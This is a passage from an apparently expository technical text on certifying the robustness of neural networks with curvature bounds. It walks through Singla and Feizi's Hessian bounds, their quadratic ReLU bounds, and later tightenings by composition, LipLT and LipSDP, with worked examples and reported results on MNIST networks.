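Reducing M or N to a single number requires the largest eigenvalue of M or the smallest eigenvalue of N, which Singla and Feizi compute by power iteration. This method starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue becomes much larger than the others. For the current unit vector u, uᵀMu approaches that eigenvalue.

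Since Mu = Σⱼ mⱼ(wⱼ·u)wⱼ, the program can perform each step by multiplying u by the weight matrix, scaling each entry of the result by its mⱼ, and multiplying by the transposed weight matrix. It therefore never has to store M.

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, but we want the largest eigenvalue with sign taken into account. These are the same if M has no negative eigenvalues. Singla and Feizi show that this holds whenever h_L ≤ 0 ≤ h_U, since every mⱼ is then at least zero. Under the same condition, every nⱼ is at most zero, so N has no positive eigenvalues and power iteration finds its smallest eigenvalue. (Their proof misprints this last inequality as "≥ 0".) Tanh, the sigmoid, softplus, GELU and SiLU all meet the condition globally.

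Power iteration can fail with local limits. If the tanh example had only its first neuron, M on the ball of radius 0.2 would be −0.408 w₁w₁ᵀ, with eigenvalues −0.816 and 0. The iteration would return −0.816, but the largest eigenvalue is 0, because the function is flat along (1, −1). With both neurons, the eigenvalues have mixed signs, and the iteration gives the right answer only because 1.540 exceeds 0.816. If two eigenvalues have equal size and opposite signs, like those of the exact Hessian at (0.5, 0), the iteration usually doesn't converge to an eigenvector.

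We can fix this by adding a multiple sI of the identity to M, which raises every eigenvalue by s. If s is at least ‖M‖, then M + sI has no negative eigenvalues, so we can run power iteration on it and subtract s from the result to get the largest eigenvalue of M. The sum Σⱼ |mⱼ|‖wⱼ‖² is always at least ‖M‖, so we can use it as s. For the single neuron above, the sum is 0.816, the shifted eigenvalues are 0 and 0.816, and the method correctly returns 0.

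A proof must also account for stopping the iteration early. For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is at most the largest eigenvalue of M, so an unfinished iteration gives a number slightly too small to be an upper bound. The error is usually tiny. For example, if M has two eigenvalues, one 90% as large as the other, and the starting vector has equal components along both eigenvectors, the result after 25 steps is about 0.05% too low. A program can add a margin and then confirm that the enlarged number s is an upper bound by checking that sI − M has no negative eigenvalue, for example with a Cholesky factorisation that allows for rounding.

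### A quadratic lower bound for ReLU networks

The sign rule is useful even where no Hessian exists. Singla and Feizi build a quadratic bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by enclosing activations between two parabolas. They start from a ball of radius ρ around x₀, which gives each hidden neuron an exact pre-activation interval [l, u]. They use the parabolas only for neurons with l < 0 < u, because ReLU is linear on any interval that does not contain zero in its interior.

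The upper parabola passes through ReLU at both ends of the interval and is tangent to it at the end further from zero:

- if |l| ≤ u, it is (−l z² + (u² + l²) z − u² l) / (u − l)²;
- if |l| > u, it is u (z − l)² / (u − l)².

CROWN's upper bound is the straight line through the same two endpoints. The parabola curves upward, so it lies below that line everywhere between the endpoints and gives a tighter bound there. When l = −1, u = 2 and z = 0, the parabola is 0.444, the line is 0.667 and ReLU is 0.

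For the lower bound, Singla and Feizi use either the constant 0 or the parabola z(z − l)/(u − l), which equals ReLU at l, 0 and u. Both are valid for every l < 0 < u, so the choice affects only tightness. The appendix selects the constant when 2|l| ≤ u, which appears to be backwards. For example, it selects the constant when l = −1 and u = 2, although the constant is 2 below ReLU at z = u and the parabola equals ReLU there. The constant has a smaller area between it and ReLU only when |l| > 2u.

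The method then replaces each ReLU in the margin with its lower bound if vⱼ is positive and its upper bound if vⱼ is negative. Substituting zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ gives a quadratic function of the input, ½xᵀPx + qᵀx + r, that lies below the margin throughout the ball. P can have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and it does not bound a Hessian.

The certificate is the distance from x₀ to the nearest point at which this quadratic reaches zero. Finding it means minimising one quadratic function subject to one quadratic constraint. The S-procedure, a result from optimisation theory, makes it possible to solve this problem exactly, even when the constraint is not convex. This approach would not work with a second hidden layer, because putting one quadratic inside another gives a polynomial of degree four.

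The parabolas depend on ρ, so the method has to search for a radius that is consistent with its own answer. If the distance it finds is at least ρ, the ball of radius ρ is safe and the search can try a larger one. Otherwise it tries a smaller one. Bisection between 0 and 5 finds the largest radius that passes. (The appendix prints these two updates in reverse.)

Singla and Feizi compared the result with CROWN's adaptive variant, which chooses the slope of its lower line separately for each neuron. They used 150 correctly classified images and a normally trained ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons. The mean certified radius was 0.592, compared with 0.501 for CROWN, when the rival was the second-highest-scoring class. The corresponding radii were 0.831 and 0.685 with a random rival, and 1.049 and 0.864 with the lowest-scoring class.

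These gains of 18% to 21% required considerably more computation. The quadratic method took 2.3 to 3.6 seconds per image and CROWN took about 0.2, though Singla and Feizi caution that the timings are not directly comparable because their code processes images in batches and CROWN's processes them one at a time.

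## Deep networks: the Hessian as a sum over layers

With two or more hidden layers, the number entering a neuron after the first hidden layer is a curved function of the network's input, so curvature created in one layer passes through all the later ones. Singla and Feizi write the Hessian exactly as a sum with one term per hidden layer (Lemma 1), then bound each term to get a curvature bound K (Theorem 4).

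### The exact formula

Take neuron j in some hidden layer, with pre-activation zⱼ and output aⱼ = σ(zⱼ), both as functions of the network's input x. The gradient of aⱼ is σ'(zⱼ)∇zⱼ. Differentiating again gives

∇²aⱼ = σ''(zⱼ) ∇zⱼ∇zⱼᵀ + σ'(zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ.

The first term is the curvature added by this neuron's activation. The second is the curvature from earlier layers, multiplied by the activation's slope. In the first hidden layer the second term is zero, because zⱼ is linear in x. The next layer's pre-activations are weighted sums of the aⱼ, so their Hessians are the same weighted sums of the ∇²aⱼ.

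Now follow the new curvature from neuron j to the margin f. On the way it picks up a weight at every connection and a slope at every later neuron. Many paths lead from j to the output, and the sum over all paths of these products is, by the chain rule, ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is the sensitivity of the margin to neuron j, which we write as qⱼ. Adding up the contributions of all neurons in layers 1 to k − 1 gives

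H(x) = Σₗ Σⱼ qⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ σ''(zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾) ∇zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾(∇zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾)ᵀ = Σₗ B⁽ˡ⁾ᵀ D⁽ˡ⁾ B⁽ˡ⁾.

B⁽ˡ⁾ is the Jacobian of layer l, the matrix whose j-th row is the gradient of zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ with respect to x. D⁽ˡ⁾ is a diagonal matrix with entries qⱼ⁽ˡ⁾σ''(zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾). With one hidden layer, B is the first weight matrix and the sensitivities qⱼ are the output weights vⱼ, so the formula reduces to the one in the previous section.

Singla and Feizi prove the lemma by induction, adding one layer at a time at the output end. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) works from the input end instead, expressing the Hessian of a network in terms of the Hessian of the same network without its first layer. Unrolling this recursion gives the same sum.

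Both factors have simple recursions. The Jacobians run forward from the input:

B⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾,  B⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ diag(σ'(z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)) B⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾.

The sensitivities run backward from the output. If W⁽ᵏ⁾ is the single row of last-layer weights for the margin (row y minus row t), then

q⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾,  q⁽ˡ⁾ = q⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ diag(σ'(z⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾)) W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

A program can therefore compute the exact Hessian at any one input by a procedure much like backpropagation.

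### Why the sign rule fails

With one hidden layer, only σ'' changes with x, so the sign of vⱼ determines which limit to use. In a deep network, the slopes σ' in both recursions also change with x. Only the gradients in the first hidden layer and the sensitivities in the last hidden layer stay fixed, and all the other gradients and sensitivities vary.

A varying sensitivity can change sign. Suppose a first-layer tanh neuron feeds two second-layer tanh neurons with weight 1 each, and their output weights are 1 and −1. The first-layer neuron's sensitivity is σ'(z₁) − σ'(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the two second-layer pre-activations. This difference is positive at some inputs and negative at others, so no fixed choice between h_L and h_U is correct. We could still bound the whole coefficient qⱼσ'' from above and below.

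Varying gradients are a bigger obstacle. If a neuron's gradient is (1, 0) at one input and (0, 1) at another, an upper bound M has to exceed both outer products. The identity matrix and many others do, but none is the smallest, because two matrices have no least upper bound under ⪯ unless one of them already bounds the other. Singla and Feizi choose multiples of the identity, M = K·I and N = −K·I. Sharifi and Fazlyab do the same for deep networks, noting that the choice may be conservative but keeps the calculation tractable.

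### From the formula to a bound

Let g and h be global limits on the activation's derivatives, so that |σ'| ≤ g and |σ''| ≤ h everywhere. For tanh, g = 1 and h ≈ 0.770. Theorem 4 replaces the norm of each Jacobian with a number r⁽ˡ⁾ and each vector of sensitivities with a vector S⁽ˡ⁾ of nonnegative numbers:

r⁽¹⁾ = ‖W⁽¹⁾‖,  r⁽ˡ⁾ = g ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖ r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾,

S⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = |W⁽ᵏ⁾|,  S⁽ˡ⁾ = g S⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ |W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾|.

The bars in the second line mean absolute values entry by entry. The curvature bound is then

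K = h Σₗ (r⁽ˡ⁾)² maxⱼ Sⱼ⁽ˡ⁾,  with l running from 1 to k − 1.

The proof is a chain of standard inequalities, and each of them discards something.

| Step | Reason | Information discarded |
|---|---|---|
| ‖H‖ ≤ Σₗ ‖BᵀDB‖ | triangle inequality | cancellation between layers |
| ‖BᵀDB‖ ≤ ‖B‖² ‖D‖ | the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms (submultiplicativity) | which neurons have steep gradients and which have large coefficients |
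| ‖D‖ = maxⱼ \|qⱼσ''(zⱼ)\| ≤ h maxⱼ \|qⱼ\| | the norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry | signs, and whether the sensitive neurons are the curved ones |
| ‖B⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ r⁽ˡ⁾ | submultiplicativity at every layer, with slopes at most g | whether successive layers stretch the same directions |
| \|qⱼ⁽ˡ⁾\| ≤ Sⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ | triangle inequality over paths, with slopes at most g | cancellation between paths |

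On top of this, the proof bounds every factor over all inputs separately, although one input determines all of them together.

Small examples show how much a single step can loosen the bound. The second row of the table uses a network with one hidden layer of two tanh neurons, one with input weights (3, 0) and output weight 0.1, and the other with input weights (0, 1) and output weight 1. The matrix construction from the previous section gives a largest eigenvalue of 0.77. Theorem 4 gives 0.77 × 3² × 1 = 6.93, because it combines the largest input weight with the largest output weight even though they belong to different neurons. Singla and Feizi therefore use the matrix construction to certify networks with one hidden layer and Theorem 4 for deeper ones.

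For the fourth row, suppose the first weight matrix doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second does the reverse. Their product is the identity, which has norm 1, but the product of their norms is 4. The theorem squares r, so this fourfold overestimate becomes a factor of 16.

The neuron whose sensitivity changed sign illustrates the last row. The true value σ'(z₁) − σ'(z₂) always lies between −1 and 1, but S adds the absolute weights and gives 2. Weights that the two classes share still cancel, because W⁽ᵏ⁾ is the difference of two rows and the theorem takes absolute values only after that subtraction. Bounding the two scores separately and adding the results would lose this cancellation.

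The separate upper and lower bounds disappear in the third row. In a softplus network whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative, every sensitivity and σ'' are nonnegative, so by Lemma 1, H is a sum of matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The margin is therefore convex and N = 0 is a valid lower bound, but Theorem 4 still gives N = −K·I. Keeping some of the sign information would not be hard. If the entries of D⁽ˡ⁾ always lie between d_L ≤ 0 and d_U ≥ 0, the layer's term lies between (r⁽ˡ⁾)²d_L·I and (r⁽ˡ⁾)²d_U·I.

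### One neuron per layer

A network with a single neuron in each layer has no directions to misalign and no paths to cancel, so it isolates the effect of depth. Take four layers, three of them with tanh, and let every weight have size s:

f(x) = s tanh(s tanh(s tanh(s x))).

The forward recursion gives r = s, s² and s³ for the three hidden layers. The backward recursion gives S = s³, s² and s. Hence

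K = 0.77 (s²·s³ + s⁴·s² + s⁶·s) = 0.77 (s⁵ + s⁶ + s⁷).

For s = 2 this is about 172, and for s = 1 it is about 2.3. With k layers, the powers run from s^(k+1) to s^(2k−1):

| Layers | s = ½ | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.77 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.54 | 37 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 2.31 | 172 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 3.08 | 739 |
| 10 | 0.00075 | 6.93 | 806,000 |

When s = 1, each extra layer adds another 0.77. When s = 2, each extra layer multiplies the largest term by s² = 4, while the product of weights used as a Lipschitz constant only doubles. The factor is squared because the Jacobian appears on both sides of D in Lemma 1. The largest term belongs to the last hidden layer, because all earlier layers have already steepened the signal its neurons receive.

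In this network, most of this growth comes from the function's actual curvature rather than from a poor bound. For s = 2, the slope at x = 0 is 2⁴ = 16, but the output stays between −2 and 2, so the function must bend sharply to flatten within a short distance. Its second derivative reaches about −108 near x = 0.069. The three hidden layers contribute about −6, −23 and −79 there, while their terms in the bound are 24.6, 49.3 and 98.5. The bound is too large because it combines the sharpest bend of each neuron with the steepest slope of the others. Tanh is steepest at 0 and bends most sharply at ±0.658, so a single input cannot produce both at the same neuron.

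The overestimate is thus a factor of only 1.6 for s = 2. For s = 1, where the true maximum is about 1.25, the factor is 1.8.

The bound loosens far more in wide networks. If a neuron reaches the output through 1,024 paths of similar strength and random sign, the paths typically add up to about √1,024 = 32 times the strength of one, while their absolute values add up to 1,024 times that strength. Trained weights aren't random, but this rough estimate suggests that the backward recursion alone could loosen the bound by an order of magnitude with each additional wide layer.

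### How loose the bound is on trained networks

Singla and Feizi compared K with the curvature at test images for fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on MNIST. For each pair of a correct class and a runner-up class with at least 100 test images, they took the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any of those images. They then averaged both this value and K over the pairs.

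All the networks in the table below were trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to cause mistakes. For the penalised networks, the training loss also included K, with a weight of 0.01.

| Network | Penalty | Curvature found at test images | Upper bound K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, sigmoid | none | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 3 layers, sigmoid | none | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | none | 87.0 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
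| 2 layers, tanh | none | 12.8 | 108 | 8.4 |
| 3 layers, tanh | none | 134 | 17,768 | 133 |
| 4 layers, tanh | none | 914 | 37,148,156 | 40,657 |
| 2 layers, sigmoid | 0.01 | 2.82 | 5.49 | 1.9 |
| 3 layers, sigmoid | 0.01 | 1.99 | 8.67 | 4.4 |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.01 | 1.68 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers, tanh | 0.01 | 3.43 | 6.35 | 1.9 |
| 3 layers, tanh | 0.01 | 2.23 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 layers, tanh | 0.01 | 1.91 | 12.2 | 6.4 |

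Without the penalty, both columns grow with depth. From two to four layers of tanh, the curvature found at test images rises about 70-fold, so deeper networks do curve more. But K rises about 345,000-fold over the same range, and most of that increase must be slack in the bound, unless these networks curve far more sharply away from the test images than at them.

The ratios are upper limits on how loose the bound is, since the true maximum over all inputs may be well above any value found at a test image. They also vary between experiments. For a four-layer sigmoid network without the penalty, a plot caption in the same appendix gives a ratio of about 15,418 rather than 3,949. The appendix doesn't explain the difference, which might come from a different training method.

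This bound is too loose to be of much use for certification. With K = 343,582, the quadratic term ½K‖δ‖² reduces the Taylor lower bound by 1 at a distance of 0.0024, while pixel values range from 0 to 1.

With the penalty, K falls to about 12 or less at every depth, and the ratio never exceeds 6.4. The improvement comes partly from flatter networks, but the slack shrank by much more than the curvature did. For the four-layer tanh network, the curvature found at test images fell by a factor of about 480 and K by a factor of about three million. Training can evidently produce weights that make these inequalities fairly tight, much as it can for interval propagation. Singla and Feizi also tried adversarial training alone, using projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of generating the altered images, and the resulting networks still had high curvature.

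The forward recursion is an obvious place to tighten the theorem. Any valid Lipschitz constant for the first l layers can replace r⁽ˡ⁾, because ‖B⁽ˡ⁾‖ never exceeds it. Singla and Feizi use the product of norms, which Entesari and Fazlyab say has limited practical utility as a Lipschitz bound.

Singla and Feizi tried simply replacing g and h with local limits in deep networks, but left out the results because the gains were insignificant. A likely reason is that g and h each have to cover every neuron. g stays at 1 if any tanh neuron can have a pre-activation of 0, and h stays at 0.770 if any can reach 0.658.

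### Computing cost

Like the global M and N, K depends only on the weights and the two classes, so it can be computed once per class pair and reused for every image. The numbers r⁽ˡ⁾ don't involve the last layer, so they are the same for all class pairs. Swapping the two classes leaves K unchanged, because S starts from absolute values.

Most of the computation for the bound goes into the spectral norms. Singla and Feizi find each one with 25 steps of power iteration on WᵀW, and each step takes two matrix–vector products. For a four-layer network with 784 inputs and 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, this takes roughly 150 million multiplications. Forming the exact Hessian from Lemma 1 at a single image takes more, about 3.5 billion, even though the bound holds for all inputs.

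The backward recursion adds very little computation if a program starts from the output, because S⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ is a single row of numbers and each further step multiplies a row by a matrix. Singla and Feizi write the recursion for all outputs at once, which requires multiplying whole matrices and is much slower when only one margin is needed.

Norms estimated by power iteration need the same safety margin as before, but here the errors compound. If each of three norms is 0.1% too small, their product is about 0.3% too small and the square of that product is about 0.6% too small.

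The curvature method took about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 seconds per image on networks with two, three and four layers, including the search for a certified radius. CROWN took about 0.2, 1.6 and 4 to 6 seconds on the same networks, subject to the earlier caveat about batches. The curvature method therefore slows down less with depth, but it certifies very little on unpenalised deep networks.

### Convolutional layers

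Singla and Feizi note that Lemma 1 applies to convolutional networks without change, but their experiments use only fully connected networks. Entesari and colleagues object that writing each convolution as a matrix would be computationally prohibitive. A layer that maps 32 channels of 32 × 32 pixels to another 32 channels of the same size has a matrix with over a billion entries, although a 3 × 3 kernel for it has only 9,216 weights.

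For a single margin, however, neither recursion needs W as an explicit matrix. Power iteration only multiplies vectors by W and Wᵀ, which can be done with a convolution and a transposed convolution. Entesari and colleagues use power iteration for convolutional norms in their own method. The backward recursion multiplies a row by |W|, which is a transposed convolution with the absolute values of the kernel. The objection therefore applies to the whole-matrix form of the recursion but not to the row form.

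A more basic limitation is that Theorem 4 does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. The theorem assumes that every layer is a linear map followed by an activation, and both of its recursions would need extra terms for the added connections.

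## Tighter deep bounds from composition, monotone activations and local slopes

Theorem 4 multiplies the norms of successive layers, adds up the absolute strengths of all paths, and applies the same limits on σ' and σ'' to every neuron. Later work improves on each of these choices. Entesari and colleagues replace the path sums with a rule for composing functions. Sharifi and Fazlyab keep the sum over layers, but use better Lipschitz constants and give each neuron its own limits. Both papers use loop transformation, which relies on the fact that activations such as tanh never decrease.

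### The composition rule

For this rule, let f and g be any smooth functions where f takes g's output as its input. L_f and L_g are their Lipschitz constants, and L_Df and L_Dg are Lipschitz constants of their Jacobians Df and Dg. The Jacobian of a single-output function is its gradient, so a Lipschitz constant of that Jacobian is a curvature bound K.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of f∘g at x is Df(g(x))Dg(x). To compare it with the Jacobian at another input y, subtract and add Df(g(x))Dg(y):

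Df(g(x))Dg(x) − Df(g(y))Dg(y) = Df(g(x)) [Dg(x) − Dg(y)] + [Df(g(x)) − Df(g(y))] Dg(y).

The norm of the first product is at most L_f·L_Dg‖x − y‖. In the second product, g moves by at most L_g‖x − y‖, so the bracket is at most L_Df·L_g‖x − y‖, and Dg(y) contributes another factor of L_g. Therefore

L_D(f∘g) ≤ L_f·L_Dg + L_Df·L_g².

This mirrors the one-variable formula, (f∘g)'' = f'(g)g'' + f''(g)(g')². Entesari and colleagues prove the rule for every ℓp norm. For non-Euclidean norms, two Lipschitz constants of g, measured in different norms, replace L_g².

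Applying the rule layer by layer gives a recursion. Let Lₗ be a Lipschitz constant of the map from the input x to the output of hidden layer l, and let Cₗ be a Lipschitz constant of that map's Jacobian. Let λₗ and κₗ be the corresponding constants for layer l alone. Then

Cₗ = λₗ Cₗ₋₁ + κₗ (Lₗ₋₁)²,  starting from L₀ = 1 and C₀ = 0.

The last layer is linear and adds no curvature, so K = ‖W⁽ᵏ⁾‖ Cₖ₋₁. Unrolling the recursion gives

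K = Σₗ ‖W⁽ᵏ⁾‖ (λₖ₋₁ ⋯ λₗ₊₁) κₗ (Lₗ₋₁)².

Each hidden layer contributes its own curvature, multiplied by the square of the stretching before it and by the amplification after it.

The rule also covers functions with many outputs. If W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights for all classes, the result bounds the Jacobian of the whole score vector, and multiplying it by √2 gives a curvature bound for every margin. Using the single row of weights for one margin never gives a looser bound, but the last step must be repeated for each pair of classes.

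The earlier network has one tanh neuron per layer and weights of size s, so λₗ = s, κₗ = 0.77s² and Lₗ₋₁ = s^(l−1). The term for layer l is then 0.77 s^(k+l), as in Theorem 4. Any global improvement therefore has to come from better Lipschitz constants for wide layers.

### The curvature of a single layer

Entesari and colleagues write a layer as x ↦ Rx + Gσ(Wx), where R, G and W are fixed matrices. A plain hidden layer has R = 0 and G = I, while a residual layer has a nonzero R that carries its input forward. The layer's Jacobian is R + G diag(σ'(Wx)) W. The matrix R cancels when we subtract the Jacobians at two inputs, so a skip connection affects λ but not κ.

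Let h be a bound on |σ''|, and let ρ be the length of the longest row of W. When the input moves by δ, the slope of neuron i changes by at most h|wᵢ·δ|, which is at most hρ‖δ‖. Multiplying by the norms of the surrounding matrices gives κ = h‖G‖‖W‖ρ (Proposition 3.5).

A second estimate accounts for the alignment between G and W. Flattening the Jacobian into a vector gives a constant plus Aσ'(Wx), where each entry of A is a weight from G times a weight from W. This is a network with one hidden layer and activation σ', which gives κ = h‖A‖‖W‖ (Theorem 3.8). The estimate is valid because the length of a flattened matrix is its Frobenius norm, which is at least its spectral norm. This estimate is never larger than the one in Proposition 3.5, and for a plain layer the two are equal because ‖A‖ = ρ.

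For plain layers, Theorem 3.9 gives κ = h‖TW‖, where the diagonal matrix T holds the length of each row of W. The paper derives this from LipSDP, an optimisation method described below, but it also has a short direct proof. The squared Frobenius norm of the change in the Jacobian is the sum over neurons of (change in slope)²‖wᵢ‖². Each term is at most h²(wᵢ·δ)²‖wᵢ‖², and these upper bounds add up to h²‖TWδ‖².

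The table compares the estimates on two small tanh examples. The first is a plain layer with two inputs and ten neurons, one with weights (2, 0) and nine with weights (0, 1). The second is the earlier network with input weights (3, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights 0.1 and 1, treated as one layer whose G is the row of output weights.

| Estimate | Formula | Plain layer, ten neurons | Two neurons with output weights |
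|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3.5 | h‖G‖‖W‖ρ | 4.62 | 6.96 |
| Theorem 3.8 | h‖A‖‖W‖ | 4.62 | 2.31 |
| Theorem 3.9 | h‖TW‖ | 3.08 | plain layers only |
| True value | | 3.08 | 0.77 |

Theorem 3.9 is exact in the first example because it accounts for the longest row pointing away from the direction where the rows are most concentrated. In the second example, Theorem 3.8 pairs the large input weight with its own small output weight, unlike Theorem 4, which gave 6.93.

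Each row of a convolutional layer's matrix holds the weights of one filter, though rows at the image border lack some of them, so ρ is the length of the longest filter. To apply Theorem 3.9, the program only has to multiply each output channel by its filter's length before measuring the norm.

### Composition against path sums

The composition rule can give a looser bound than Theorem 4. For example, the Hessian of f(x) = tanh(x₁) + … + tanh(x₁₀₂₄) is diagonal and has norm at most 0.77. Theorem 4 gives this same bound because the largest output weight is 1. Composing the tanh layer with the final sum gives 0.77 × 32 = 24.6, because the row of 1,024 ones has Euclidean norm 32.

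Treating the last hidden layer and the output row as a single layer removes this loss. If v is the output row, then ‖A‖ is at most the largest |vⱼ| times ‖W‖, so with Theorem 3.8 the last hidden layer's term is no larger than in Theorem 4. In the example, this again gives 0.77.

Composition compares better as depth increases. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation τ, the absolute values in a column add up to about 817τ, while the spectral norm is only about 64τ. Composition therefore tightens the bound by a factor of about 13 at every such matrix between a hidden layer and the output, while the output row loosens it by a factor of up to 32 only once. Using ρ‖W‖ instead of ‖W‖² for the layer's own curvature also reduces the bound by about half. On these estimates, the two approaches give roughly equal bounds after one wide matrix, and composition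 is tighter by a growing factor after that. Trained weights are not random, so the depth at which the bounds are equal can differ.

Entesari and colleagues tested a six-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST with a curvature penalty. They used each bound in Singla and Feizi's certification procedure, so only the curvature bounds differed, and the bound from composition gave larger certified radii. Training can adapt the weights to whichever bound it penalises, so this result is weaker evidence about networks trained without a penalty.

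If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, all the factors λ and L can be replaced by 1, and the bound becomes the sum K = κ₁ + κ₂ + …. For plain tanh layers with ‖W‖ ≤ 1, each κ is at most 0.77, so K grows at most linearly with depth, whatever the width.

However, a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself limit curvature. The residual layer x − (2/w) tanh(wx) has slopes between −1 and 1 for every w > 0, but its second derivative reaches 1.54w. The sum stays small only if each κ is also small.

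### Loop transformation

The product of norms uses only the largest slope of the activation, which is 1 for tanh, so it gives the same bound for tanh as for an activation whose slope ranges from −1 to 1. Loop transformation, a technique from control theory, also uses the fact that the slope of tanh is never negative. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) applies it to Lipschitz constants in a method called LipLT.

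Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W⁽²⁾σ(W⁽¹⁾x), and suppose that the slope of σ lies between α and β. Split the activation into a line and a remainder, σ(z) = dz + ψ(z), with d = (α + β)/2. The slope of ψ lies between −(β − α)/2 and (β − α)/2. The network becomes

f(x) = d W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾x + W⁽²⁾ψ(W⁽¹⁾x).

The first part is linear, so its exact Lipschitz constant is d‖W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾‖. Only the second part needs a product of norms. Adding the two gives

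L = ½(α + β) ‖W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾‖ + ½(β − α) ‖W⁽²⁾‖ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖.

Since ‖W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾‖ ≤ ‖W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖, L never exceeds the product-of-norms bound β‖W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖. For tanh, L is the average of ‖W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾‖ and ‖W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖.

In an earlier example, W⁽¹⁾ doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and W⁽²⁾ does the reverse. The product of the norms is 4 and the norm of the product is 1, so LipLT gives a bound of 2.5. The true constant with tanh between the two layers is 1.

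The midpoint is the best choice of d when all neurons have the same slope range. As d rises from 0 to the midpoint, the linear part grows in proportion to ‖W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾‖, while the remainder shrinks in proportion to the larger quantity ‖W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖. Beyond the midpoint, both parts grow.

Fazlyab and colleagues assume that the activation never decreases, but their comparison with the product of norms holds whenever α ≥ −β, so it also covers GELU, whose slope lies between −0.129 and 1.129. In the example above, the bound with GELU falls from 4.52 to 3.02.

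Skip connections can make the gain larger. The function x − tanh x has slopes between 0 and 1, but adding the Lipschitz constants of its two terms gives a bound of 2. Writing tanh x as ½x + ψ(x), where ψ has Lipschitz constant ½, turns the function into ½x − ψ(x). Adding the constants now gives ½ + ½ = 1, the exact value.

### LipLT in deep networks

In a deep network, LipLT splits every activation in the same way and then expands the result. For three weight matrices with tanh between them, the bound is

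¼ ( ‖W⁽³⁾W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖W⁽³⁾W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖W⁽³⁾‖‖W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖W⁽³⁾‖‖W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖ ).

The same pattern holds at any depth for slopes between 0 and 1. We can either multiply neighbouring matrices together or split the product between them and take the norm of each part. LipLT averages the results over all combinations of these choices, and no term in the average exceeds the product of all the norms. If the matrices in the example above alternate, so that W⁽³⁾ = W⁽¹⁾, LipLT gives 3.5, while the product of the norms is 8 and the true constant is 2.

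One entry in LipLT's average is the full product of norms, so with l matrices the bound is smaller than that product by at most a factor of 2^(l−1). In the four-layer tanh network where K was about 40,000 times the curvature found at test images, Theorem 4 uses products of at most three norms. LipLT could lower those products by at most a factor of 4 and their squares by at most a factor of 16, so K would still be at least 2,500 times the curvature found.

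The gain can still be large on trained networks. Fazlyab and colleagues trained convolutional ReLU networks with LipLT in the training loss, then computed the networks' constants by both methods. LipLT works for ReLU because it needs only slopes. The constants below are for the whole score vector, multiplied by √2 to cover any margin.

| Data set | Product of norms | LipLT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
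| MNIST | 2,759.63 | 419.83 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 139.75 | 23.43 | 6.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057.00 | 60.37 | 34 |

Computing the constant for each margin directly lowered the MNIST average further, to 64.10 with LipLT and 266.08 with the product of norms. At a radius of 1.58, certified accuracy on the MNIST test images was 63.37% with LipLT but barely 1% with the product of norms. These certificates use Lipschitz constants, whereas a curvature bound uses the squares of such constants, so making a constant 4 times smaller makes its term 16 times smaller.

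The number of matrix norms LipLT must compute grows with the square of the depth, whereas the product bound needs one per layer. A GPU can compute many of these norms in parallel, and Fazlyab and colleagues report that the running time then grows only linearly with depth.

Entesari and colleagues use LipLT for both Lₗ and λₗ in their recursion. LipLT doesn't improve λₗ for a single plain layer, because there is no second matrix to multiply with, so the amplification after layer l remains a product of norms. We can tighten this factor by replacing λₖ₋₁ ⋯ λₗ₊₁ and ‖W⁽ᵏ⁾‖ with one LipLT constant for the network after layer l. Expanding the difference between two products of Jacobians one layer at a time shows that these terms only have to bound the Jacobian of that remaining network as a whole.

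### LipSDP

LipSDP extracts more from the same slope limits, at a higher computing cost. Suppose that two inputs differ by Δx, and that the pre-activation and output of neuron i change by Δzᵢ and Δaᵢ. Because the slope stays between α and β,

(Δaᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each such inequality by a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ with

‖Δf‖² + 2 Σᵢ tᵢ (Δaᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

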